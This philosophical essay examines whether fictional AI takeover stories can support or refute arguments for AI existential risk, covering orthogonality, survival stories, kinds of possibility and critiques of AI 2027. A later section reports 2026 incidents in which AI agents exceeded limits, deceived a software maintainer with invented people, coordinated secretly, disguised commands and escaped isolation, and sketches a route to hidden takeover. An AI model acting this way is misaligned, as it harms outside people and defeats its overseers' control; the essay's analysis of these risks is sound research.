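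A consistent takeover story has similar limits. The table lists four objections to an argument for AI risk and what would answer each one.

| Objection | What would answer it | Can a takeover story do this? |
|---|---|---|
| "The premises contradict each other." | One consistent case in which they are all true | Yes |
| "Nobody has said how it could happen." | A description of the important steps | Yes, if the story includes them |
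| "The conclusion does not follow." | A proof that covers every case in which the premises are true | No |
| "One of the premises is false." | Evidence about the actual world | No |

### Müller and Cannon's charge

A detailed version of the first objection comes from the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They set out the case for AI risk differently from Cappelen and colleagues:

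1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the first premise it means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities, which a superintelligence would have to a much higher degree. In the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's own definition, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

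An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through. For example, every bank lends money, and the Thames has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the Thames has two lenders. The obvious repair is to use the same meaning in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try this with each meaning.

They think the second premise is false if both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this is pointless, and a system that far exceeds us in every respect should be able to do the same.

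If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and work out, for example, that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view as the general does would stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

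Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the risk argument suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they also suppose that it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is general enough to create the risk and also instrumental enough to rule out ethical reflection.

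This amounts to a charge of contradiction, because it implies that the premises can't both be true if we stick to one meaning. Cannon asked for criticism in a post on the forum LessWrong called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* In the discussion, the two philosophers put their doubt more simply, asking whether a superintelligence can be out of human control and also have any goal at all.

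A story can help answer the objection that a superintelligence could not have bad goals. It only has to describe one AI that is capable enough to escape human control and keeps a destructive goal, not show that every goal is possible. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the case for risk needs only the weaker claim.

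### Could such an AI keep its goal?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could think about ethics as well as we can, but this would not usually change its goals. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

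There are exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also thinks that the complaint about AlphaGo+++ confuses being able to consider a claim with accepting it. A superintelligence could consider any claim that we can, but it would not accept them all. Intelligence makes us less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins. The program could fail to accept that claim because it is intelligent, rather than because of a gap in its thinking.

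The weak point of this reply is an assumption that Häggström admits is slightly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why the AI couldn't see, by some more fundamental standard, that preserving ecosystems is better. Häggström answered that, in that case, the AI's goal would never have been simply to make paperclips. But this assumes that a superintelligence can have a simple, stable goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon doubt. An author who merely writes that the AI "cared only about paperclips" makes the same assumption.

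Two comments on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* avoid this problem. One is that humans have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals, yet Hitler pursued a murderous goal for many years. Anything that has happened is consistent, so human-level general intelligence doesn't rule out terrible goals. Müller and Cannon could answer that a superintelligence would reason better than Hitler did, but they would then need to show that better reasoning leads to better goals, not just that a superintelligence would be able to reflect.

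The other commenter argues that even if reflection always led to good goals, an AI might be too busy to reflect. It could destroy all life, spend 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then decide that Go doesn't matter. The commenter doesn't believe that reflection always leads to good goals, but the example shows that an AI able to reflect could still do so too late.

### When morality would stop the AI

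Häggström describes one set of views that would rescue Müller and Cannon's conclusion, and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It has three parts:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maker would give up its goal, unless making paperclips happened to be morally good. Häggström is sceptical but does not rule this out.

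Some of these ideas are popular among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, which in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it.

But Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, as long as the professor's statements don't count as sincere moral judgements. They would say the same of an AI that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. This argument is convincing because how we classify the AI's statements doesn't affect what it does.

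The Tall Order is a stronger claim, since it implies that enough intelligence guarantees moral behaviour. If it is true, it is presumably true in every possible world, so a story about a superintelligent paperclip maker that kills everyone is as impossible as one that relies on the wrong answer to P versus NP. We must therefore assume that the Tall Order is false before the story can show that Müller and Cannon's premises are compatible, which makes this another case of relative consistency.

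But the Tall Order would not rule out every story of destruction. In a case Bostrom considered, pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, so a superintelligence would have a moral reason to convert all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think that calling this outcome an existential risk would go against the spirit of the word "risk" if it really were the best outcome.

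### What "intelligent" has to mean in the story

To answer Müller and Cannon, an author has to use "intelligent" in one sense throughout the story, and it has to be the sense the argument needs. We can test the first condition by replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears. Suppose the author defines a superintelligent AI as one that beats every human at Go. In chapter 6, the AI talks several generals into surrendering "because it was superintelligent". After the replacement, the generals surrender because the AI beats every human at Go, but skill at Go doesn't explain how it persuaded them.

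The author could keep the weak definition and change the plot so that the Go program overheats its computer and starts a fire, which spreads to a military base, and the confusion sets off a nuclear war that kills everyone. The sentence "a superintelligent AI destroyed humanity" is now true in the story, and the author has used "superintelligent" consistently. But nobody doubted that a fire could start a war, so the story proves only that the wording is consistent. Frege made the same complaint when Hilbert reinterpreted "point" and "line".

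The argument needs intelligence that is instrumental but broad enough to cover planning, engineering, persuasion and whatever else a takeover requires. An author can stipulate that a machine has such intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, measures intelligence purely by behaviour and leaves aside whether the machine is conscious or really understands anything. Machines that behaved in superintelligent ways would transform the world either way.

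An AI intelligent in this sense has to understand ethics very well, because it has to predict how people will react to what it does. Müller and Cannon might object that it still lacks something that general intelligence includes, such as being moved by moral reasons. A defender can accept this as long as nothing in the plot depends on the missing part. The AI can keep promises when that is useful, for example, but if it wins allies by keeping them even when this harms its goal, the author has given it a moral motive that it isn't supposed to have.

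The author also has to distinguish the AI's final goals from those that are only means. A commenter on Cannon's post imagined a person who believes that the people around them are unconscious simulations, and that the real humans are locked in secret prisons and will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. This person would bribe, steal and kill to make White win. The example shows that a reflective human could behave just like AlphaGo+++, but not that a reflective mind could go on caring about Go for its own sake, because this person's final goal is to save humanity. The commenter used a human only to help readers imagine the attitude, and thought that an AI could lack any concern for people.

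### Survival stories and validity

A takeover story can't show that an argument is valid, but a counter-story can show that it is invalid. The obvious candidates are the four *survival stories* that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe, in which humanity avoids destruction by AI:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
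- *Alignment:* AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. It need not be a moral saint, and might care only about mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space.
- *Oversight:* AI becomes extremely powerful and some systems would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth, *multipolar* story, which Leonard Dung had suggested. In it, many superhuman AI systems exist, and the ones with good goals restrain the others.

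None of these survival stories is a counter-story to the two-premise argument, because that argument is valid. Svarc makes this explicit by treating a survival story as a claim incompatible with the two premises taken together. But some are counter-stories to a shorter argument that leaves out the second premise: "AI will become extremely powerful, so it will destroy humanity."

| Survival story | Which premise is false? | Is it a counter-story to the shorter argument? |
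|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The first | No, because AI never becomes extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | The first | No, for the same reason |
| Alignment | The second | Yes |
| Oversight | The second | Yes |
| Multipolar | The second | Yes |

A counter-story has to be consistent, not likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that oversight would probably fail in the long run, because small risks add up over thousands of years. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. This is a good reason not to rely on oversight, but a story in which oversight keeps working is still consistent. They also mention a story in which AI systems keep trying to destroy us and, by incredible luck, fail every time. Even that story would be enough to show that the shorter argument is invalid.

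In some of the paper's other examples, AI takes over and humanity survives. In one, AI seizes the Earth and leaves humans to live in something like a wildlife refuge. In another, humans escape to Mars. These are counter-stories to the argument "AI will take over, so it will destroy humanity". The refuge example is borderline, because its inhabitants might have too little freedom to count as having survived in the paper's sense.

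Müller and Cannon's version concludes only that there is a *risk*, so it needs a different kind of counter-story. Someone who plays Russian roulette and lives has still taken a risk, so humanity's survival would not show that the conclusion was false. The counter-story has to be one in which their premises are true and there is no risk. Suppose superintelligence is coming, humans won't be able to control it once it arrives, and it could in principle have any goal, but engineers have a perfectly reliable way to give it a harmless one before they switch it on. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which goals an AI could have.

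In the LessWrong discussion, Müller and Cannon offered a more formal version that adds the premise that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligence that is out of control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. This premise makes the argument valid but is false in the story about the engineers. We can make any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". Critics who doubted that the conclusion followed will now doubt the new premise.

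### The conditional premise

The second premise of the argument that Cappelen and colleagues discuss is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Suppose someone gives you a warning of the same form: "If you take the mountain road tonight, you will crash." A friend took the road last night and crashed. The warning would have been correct about that drive, but you can't tell from one crash whether it is correct about yours. You would want to know whether the road is icy, or how many of last night's drivers got home.

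A takeover story is like the friend's drive, except that it is fictional. It makes the premise true only of the events in the story. But the argument is about a future we don't know yet, so it needs a connection that holds reliably across the different ways AI might become powerful.

Sample figures from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate how much a story leaves open. They imagine people with different views about how likely each survival story is if the previous ones fail. In their original scheme, only two survival stories, alignment and oversight, remain once AI is extremely powerful, so the chance of destruction is the chance that alignment fails times the chance that oversight then fails. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of success gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

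| | Chance that alignment works | Chance that oversight works if alignment fails | Chance of destruction once AI is extremely powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 20% | 10% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 81% |

All five people can agree that a takeover story is consistent. The strong optimist just thinks the events it describes would happen in about one case in a hundred. A hundred takeover stories wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because writers choose how their stories end.

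An argument that applies to many kinds of AI at once could support a reliable connection. The usual candidate is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will seek them. Svarc objects that this doesn't establish *how much* power they will seek. A parent needs some money and influence to look after a child, but more is not always better. To get from instrumental convergence to destruction, we would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best way to achieve its goals overall, even if that destroys humanity.

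Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this point. They mention work by the philosopher Gallow showing that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about the AI's goals. They suggest adding assumptions about the AI's circumstances. For example, an AI would have more reason to seek power if its makers constantly replaced it with better models and frustrated its goals. This makes the link between having goals and seeking power more believable, but only for AI systems in those circumstances. They add that they need instrumental convergence only to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points.

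The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds a similar gap in discussions of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's arguments show that an AI wouldn't have to share our motives. According to the post, people then mistake this theoretical possibility for a stronger claim, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. A takeover story can support the possibility, but readers could easily make the same mistake.

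Another way to protect a conditional premise is to add exceptions. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. A story in which war ends all AI research is then not a counter-story. But Chalmers doesn't count everything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty. The claim "extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it" has this problem. No survival story is a counter-story to it, but it gives us no reason to expect destruction.

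### Who has to prove what?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hope that their survival stories will shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who would have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising arguments that it won't. They suspect that many sceptics rely on assumptions about the future as speculative as any story of destruction. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh calls their approach a refreshing reversal, because a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what might save it, when people normally assume survival and ask what might go wrong.

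Svarc puts the burden of proof on people who argue that AI is dangerous, and demands a concrete story of destruction from them. A detailed takeover story would meet part of this. But Svarc also wants a reason to be less confident that alignment will work, and a description of how alignment could fail is not by itself a reason to think that it will.

A commenter on LessWrong similarly suggested that Müller and Cannon describe a possible world in which the premises of the risk argument are true and its conclusion is false. They replied that they only wanted to see a sound argument for the risk. Their reply is reasonable, because a critic can point out that a word changes its meaning within the argument without having to predict what will happen.

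Each person's burden of proof depends on what they have claimed. Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments in numbered premises, because we can then see what an opponent has to deny and the consequences of denying it. Similarly, if critics called a takeover contradictory, a consistent takeover story means they have to reject one of its assumptions or drop the charge. Critics who said that a premise of the risk argument was false, or that its conclusion didn't follow, can accept the whole story without needing a new reply.

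Anyone who is *sure* that humanity will survive should explain why, as Cappelen and colleagues say. But a sceptic who merely doubts that AI will destroy us doesn't have to choose a survival story, because we might survive in a way that nobody has listed. Dung made this point about their method, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that the method gives only an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt that the true figure is much lower. If you list all the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, they say, the friend is unlikely to miss it for some other reason. That inference works for parties because we have been to many of them, but nobody has yet seen extremely powerful AI arrive.

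On Häggström's account, proponents have less to prove. A risk is just a probability above zero, so uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. This conclusion is easier to defend but much weaker, since it would be true even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Häggström believes the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years is much higher, roughly 10%. A consistent takeover story is compatible with either figure, and he argues for his own separately in a book.

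## What separates a consistent story from a physically possible one and a realistic one?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot", including "nothing can travel faster than light", "you cannot leave the palace" (said when the doors are locked), and the claim that nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour. The laws of physics allow a trip that fast, and the International Space Station covers the same distance in under a quarter of an hour. The trip is impossible only if we also hold fixed which aircraft exist. When we ask whether an AI could take over, we likewise have to decide which facts to hold fixed.

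We can test a story by choosing a set of claims and checking whether the story is consistent with them. A larger set makes a harder test. The table starts with the story alone and adds claims in each row.

| Verdict | What the story has to be consistent with | An example that passes here but fails in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent as written | Only itself | The AI pays its suppliers in gold whose atoms have 78 protons. |
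| Metaphysically possible | Also mathematics, what its words mean and what things essentially are | The AI's probe reaches the nearest star in a week. |
| Physically possible | Also the laws of physics | The AI takes over a thousand fusion power stations that were already running in 2026. |
| Realistic | Also the actual starting conditions, resources and time | |

The sentence about gold doesn't contradict itself, but atoms with 78 protons are platinum. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that having 79 protons is essential to gold, so a substance with any other number would not be gold, however much it looked like it. Chemists and physicists had to discover that number by experiment, so a reader who knew only logic and the ordinary meaning of "gold" could not find the problem in the story. This is one reason conceiving of something is imperfect evidence that it is possible.

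The nearest star is more than four light years away, so the probe would have to travel over 200 times as fast as light. This is physically impossible, though it doesn't contradict the meaning of "probe" or "star". Fusion power is physically possible, since the Sun runs on it, but in 2026 there were no fusion power stations for an AI to take over.

A realistic story is also physically possible, and a physically possible story is also consistent, because each test adds claims that the story must fit, and adding claims can only reduce the ways they could all be true together. The reverse isn't true, so a critic who shows that a story is unrealistic hasn't shown that it breaks a law of physics, let alone that it contradicts itself.

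Some philosophers, called *necessitarians*, would merge two of the rows because they think the laws of nature hold in every metaphysically possible world. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, argued that a property such as mass has its causal powers essentially. On this view, if we imagine objects that disobey the law of gravitation, we are imagining objects with a different property, which the encyclopedia calls "schmass". *Contingentists* think the laws could have been different. The dispute makes no difference here, since a takeover story that breaks our laws is physically impossible on either view.

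### Why "realistic" needs a definition of its own

Philosophers usually treat "nomologically possible" (from the Greek word for law) as a near synonym of "physically possible". Neither term takes the actual starting conditions into account, so we need another that does.

The word "realistic" restricts only where a story starts. After that, the AI can build anything it has the materials and time to build. A one-hour flight to New York this afternoon is unrealistic, but a story in which an AI spends ten years developing a faster aircraft may be realistic. "Technologically possible" would be too narrow a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* distinguishes it from what physics allows in theory, but it usually refers to what people can do with existing machines, and an AI in a story may invent new ones.

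A story can also be unrealistic without anyone knowing it. Suppose a story has an AI get into a power company's computers through a flaw in a particular program. Whether the program has that flaw is a fact about the starting conditions. If the program doesn't have it, the story is unrealistic, even if every expert would believe it.

To judge whether a story is realistic, we describe its starting conditions in broad terms, such as how many people, power stations and computer chips there are. Many different futures are compatible with a description like this. If we specified the exact state of every particle instead, and the laws of nature are deterministic, only one future would be possible. Every story except the one that comes true would then be unrealistic, and we couldn't tell in advance which one that was.

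### An economy that doubles every month

Suppose an AI runs an economy on the sunlight that reaches the Earth and doubles the economy's energy use every month. How long can the doubling continue?

We can start with the world's current energy use. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* reports a total supply of just over 600 exajoules in 2025, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which we can round to 2 × 10¹³.

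At the top of the atmosphere, a surface directly facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, 6.37 million metres. Multiplying the disc's area by 1,360 gives a total supply of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives 1.75 × 10¹⁷, using slightly larger values for the radius and the power per square metre.

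The sunlight therefore provides about 8,500 times the energy the economy uses at the start. Thirteen doublings multiply the economy's energy use by 8,192, so it reaches that limit after about 13 months.

| Doublings | Energy use in watts | Compared with the sunlight that the Earth intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 12% |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 48% |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 96% |
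| 14 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 193% |
| 24 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | About 2,000 times as much |

An author could write that the economy "doubled every month for two years" without contradicting anything else in the story. The story would be consistent but physically impossible.

The inputs are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to make room for 24 doublings. Clouds and the Earth's surface reflect about 31% of the sunlight, which leaves 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the economy reaches the limit about half a month sooner. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* notes that "total energy supply" counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, including the large share that engines and power stations waste. If an economy that ran on sunlight needed only half as much energy at the start, it could double once more.

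The author could instead have the AI switch to fusion power when the sunlight runs out. But almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the Earth would have to radiate into space. To radiate the 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts that the AI needs after 24 doublings, the Earth's surface would have to be at nearly 1,600 °C, hot enough to melt iron. Moving the economy into space works better, because the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, a million times what the AI needs. So the limit of 13 doublings applies only to an economy on Earth, and a critic would be wrong to use it against a story set in space.

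A story with ten doublings stays well below the limit. This doesn't prove that it is physically possible, since some other law might rule it out, but the supply of sunlight doesn't. Whether it is realistic is a different question, and there are several reasons for doubt:

- *The start is wrong.* Fossil fuels provided 86.2% of the world's energy in 2025, so the actual economy doesn't run on sunlight. To replace the fossil fuels and double the total in one month, the AI would need more than 14 times as much solar energy as all non-fossil sources provide now.
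- *The panels need space.* Ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity. Even if none of the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts were lost in the air, the panels would have to cover about 85% of the planet, including most of the oceans.
- *The growth is very fast.* Solar energy grew by around 30% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). At that rate it doubles every 2.6 years, and ten doublings take 26 years instead of ten months.

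The last point is weaker than it looks, because past growth isn't a law of nature and an AI might build much faster than we do. But making solar panels takes energy, which limits how fast an AI could add more. Suppose a panel needs six months to generate the energy used to make it. Even if the AI used all its energy to make panels, its energy supply would take just over four months to double. To double it every month, the AI would need panels that generate the energy used to make them in about six weeks. An author who wants the story to be realistic has to explain how the AI gets such panels and how long that takes.

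### Steps that are possible only separately

A takeover story needs one possible world where all its steps happen, not just a possible world for each step. Suppose one seat is left on the last flight home. Ann could take it, and so could Bea, but no world that fits the facts about the flight has both of them home tonight. Kment (2017), in *Notes to Varieties of Modality*, likewise explains possibility relative to a set of claims in terms of worlds where the claims are *jointly* true.

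Whether two steps exclude each other depends on what we hold fixed. No law of physics stops an airline from adding a seat, so it is physically possible for Ann and Bea both to get home, but it is unrealistic with this aircraft on this evening. Someone who checks a story only against physics will miss this kind of conflict. Such conflicts are probably more common in takeover stories than violations of physical law, because an AI's plans usually compete for the same chips, money, workers and time.

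The solar economy is another example. A story could have an AI either cover 85% of the planet with solar panels or keep its plans secret until the day it takes over, but it is hard to see how the same AI could do both, since any ship's crew would notice the panels.

We can avoid the mistake by checking whether each step is still possible after the earlier steps. Once Ann has taken the seat, Bea can't take it. If every step is possible when it occurs, the whole sequence is possible.

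### What has happened is possible

Calculations can rule steps out, but they rarely show that a step could happen. Actual events can show this, because whatever is true is possible, a principle that logicians call the *T axiom*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the axiom fails for obligation, since people often don't do what they are obliged to do. It does hold for the kinds of possibility in our table. If something happened last summer, we know it was consistent with the laws of physics and with the conditions at the time, even if we don't know how it happened.

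In July 2026, AI agents went beyond their intended limits in two large incidents, one of which involved a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the human maintainer, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

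The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic puts the figure for its own model at nine out of 43 runs.

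It is unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, for bad reasons, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

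The other incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult security tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They used a shared software store as a message board, divided up the work, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Some of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answers to their tasks, because they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. Their efforts didn't improve their scores.

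*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives further details from an independent investigation of the incident. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised which command it was running.

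The table compares these events with some typical steps of a takeover story.

| Step in a takeover story | What happened in July 2026 | Is the step more credible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break rules without anyone telling them to. | They did so in both incidents. | Yes |
| Agents that people meant to keep apart work together. | Hundreds of them did, for several days. | Yes, at this scale |
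| An AI tricks people into helping it. | An agent tried, but the maintainer refused. | The attempt is, but not the success. |
| An AI hides from its makers for a long time. | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages in May, but the company didn't grasp their significance until July. | Partly, because the agents benefited from poor oversight |
| An AI seeks lasting power over people. | The agents were trying to pass tests. | Only slightly |
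| An AI controls armies or industry. | Nothing similar happened. | No |

In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal treats the Hugging Face incident as a low-stakes example of an AI doing harm without malice, as the imaginary paperclip maker does. The comparison is reasonable for the early part of the paperclip story. Nothing in the incident matches the later part, where the AI defeats everyone who tries to stop it. OpenAI ended the incident after a security alert.

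Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her account of the remaining steps, agents would set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company and win over newer models as they arrive. The company would hand them more and more work until they controlled it. By then governments and armies might depend on the same systems, and the agents could seize power. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to set up the hidden operation within six months, and calls the rest plausible.

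A commenter on Cotra's post listed other routes, including a sudden robot coup, a biological weapon and nuclear weapons, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. That doesn't contradict Cotra, whose six months apply only to the hidden operation. "More than 50% of the way" is a judgement about progress so far, and it doesn't establish that the remaining steps are possible. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would keep handing over its work after discovering something like this.

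Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that the agents "went rogue". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and thinks talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility. She may be right about the blame, but the incident is still just as useful as evidence that such events are possible. If AI companies are careless, their carelessness is one of the actual starting conditions, and an author may use it. Her criticism does mean that the incident gives little support to a story in which the AI escapes from a company that takes every sensible precaution.

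The starting conditions also change. OpenAI and AISI have tightened their controls since July, so the same events might no longer be realistic.

### Can we define "realistic" without probability?

Suppose an AI needs to read an encrypted file. The key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The AI guesses one at random and gets it right. This breaks no law of nature, takes less than a second and requires only equipment the AI already has. The step is therefore realistic by our definition, but most readers would call it unrealistic.

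If we required a realistic story to have a minimum probability, such as one in a thousand, almost any detailed story would fail. When we toss a coin 100 times, the exact sequence of heads and tails we get had a probability of about one in 10³⁰, though nothing remarkable has happened. An accurate history of last year, written in enough detail, would have been just as improbable beforehand.

We could apply the minimum to the kind of event instead of the exact details. Getting roughly 50 heads is likely, even though each particular sequence isn't. But then we have to choose which kind of event a step counts as. The same step could be described as "the AI reads the file", which might be quite likely because the AI could bribe someone or find a copy, or as "the AI guesses the key", which is extremely unlikely. People who disagree about a story can each choose the description that suits them.

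We also don't know where the probabilities would come from. AISI calls the behaviour it saw "possible, sustained, and new", but can't say how likely it is under other conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that when OpenAI published six more cases of unexpected behaviour, it warned that they did not show how often its models misbehave. We have no cases at all of the later steps of a takeover.

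We might instead call a step realistic if the agent is *able* to do it with what it has. Williamson, in *Modal Science*, counts "immediate practical possibility" as an objective kind of possibility, like physical possibility, and distinguishes it from questions about what we know or believe. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination might open it by luck, but we wouldn't say that they are able to open it. This approach gives the right answer about the encrypted file without requiring a probability estimate.

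A critic can reply that being able to do something just means that you would usually succeed if you tried, and "usually" is a word about probability. This objection has some merit. We can often tell who is able to open a safe without estimating a probability, but in hard cases, such as whether an AI is able to persuade a general to change sides, we would want to know how often it would work. Ability also covers only what the AI does, and many takeover stories depend on what other people fail to do, such as governments failing to react in time.

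It therefore seems best to leave probability out of the definition of "realistic", even though the word will mean less than it does in everyday speech. Two people can then agree that an AI has enough chips, money and time for its plan, even if one thinks the plan would work nine times in ten and the other thinks it would almost never work. If the plan depends on a lucky guess, the author should state the odds separately.

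## Where have critics found contradictions in published takeover stories?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the clearest charge of contradiction. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't fit the medical progress the story assumes.

The passage at issue covers 2028 to 2030. OpenBrain's latest AI, Agent-5, makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both. By then there are cures for most diseases. Buterin cites a graphic accompanying the story that also shows cancer and ageing cured by 2029. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, mainly with biological weapons.

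Buterin objects that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He calls this "incompatible" with the story's medical advances. If ageing is curable in 2029, people in 2030 should also be much better protected against infection. He thinks technologies already in development might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 18, combining a factor of 4 from cleaner indoor air, 3 from immediate testing and 1.5 from a stronger immune response. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population, so a cut of that size would stop a measles outbreak from growing. He doesn't think humanity would easily win a war against such an AI, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the AI from trying.

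We can write the charge out as three claims:

1. By mid-2030 one AI can overwhelm everyone else.
2. Everyone else's defences are about as weak as they are today.
3. Medicine can cure cancer and ageing.

These claims don't contradict each other. To get a contradiction, we have to add a fourth:

4. If medicine has advanced that far, everyone else's defences have improved a great deal too.

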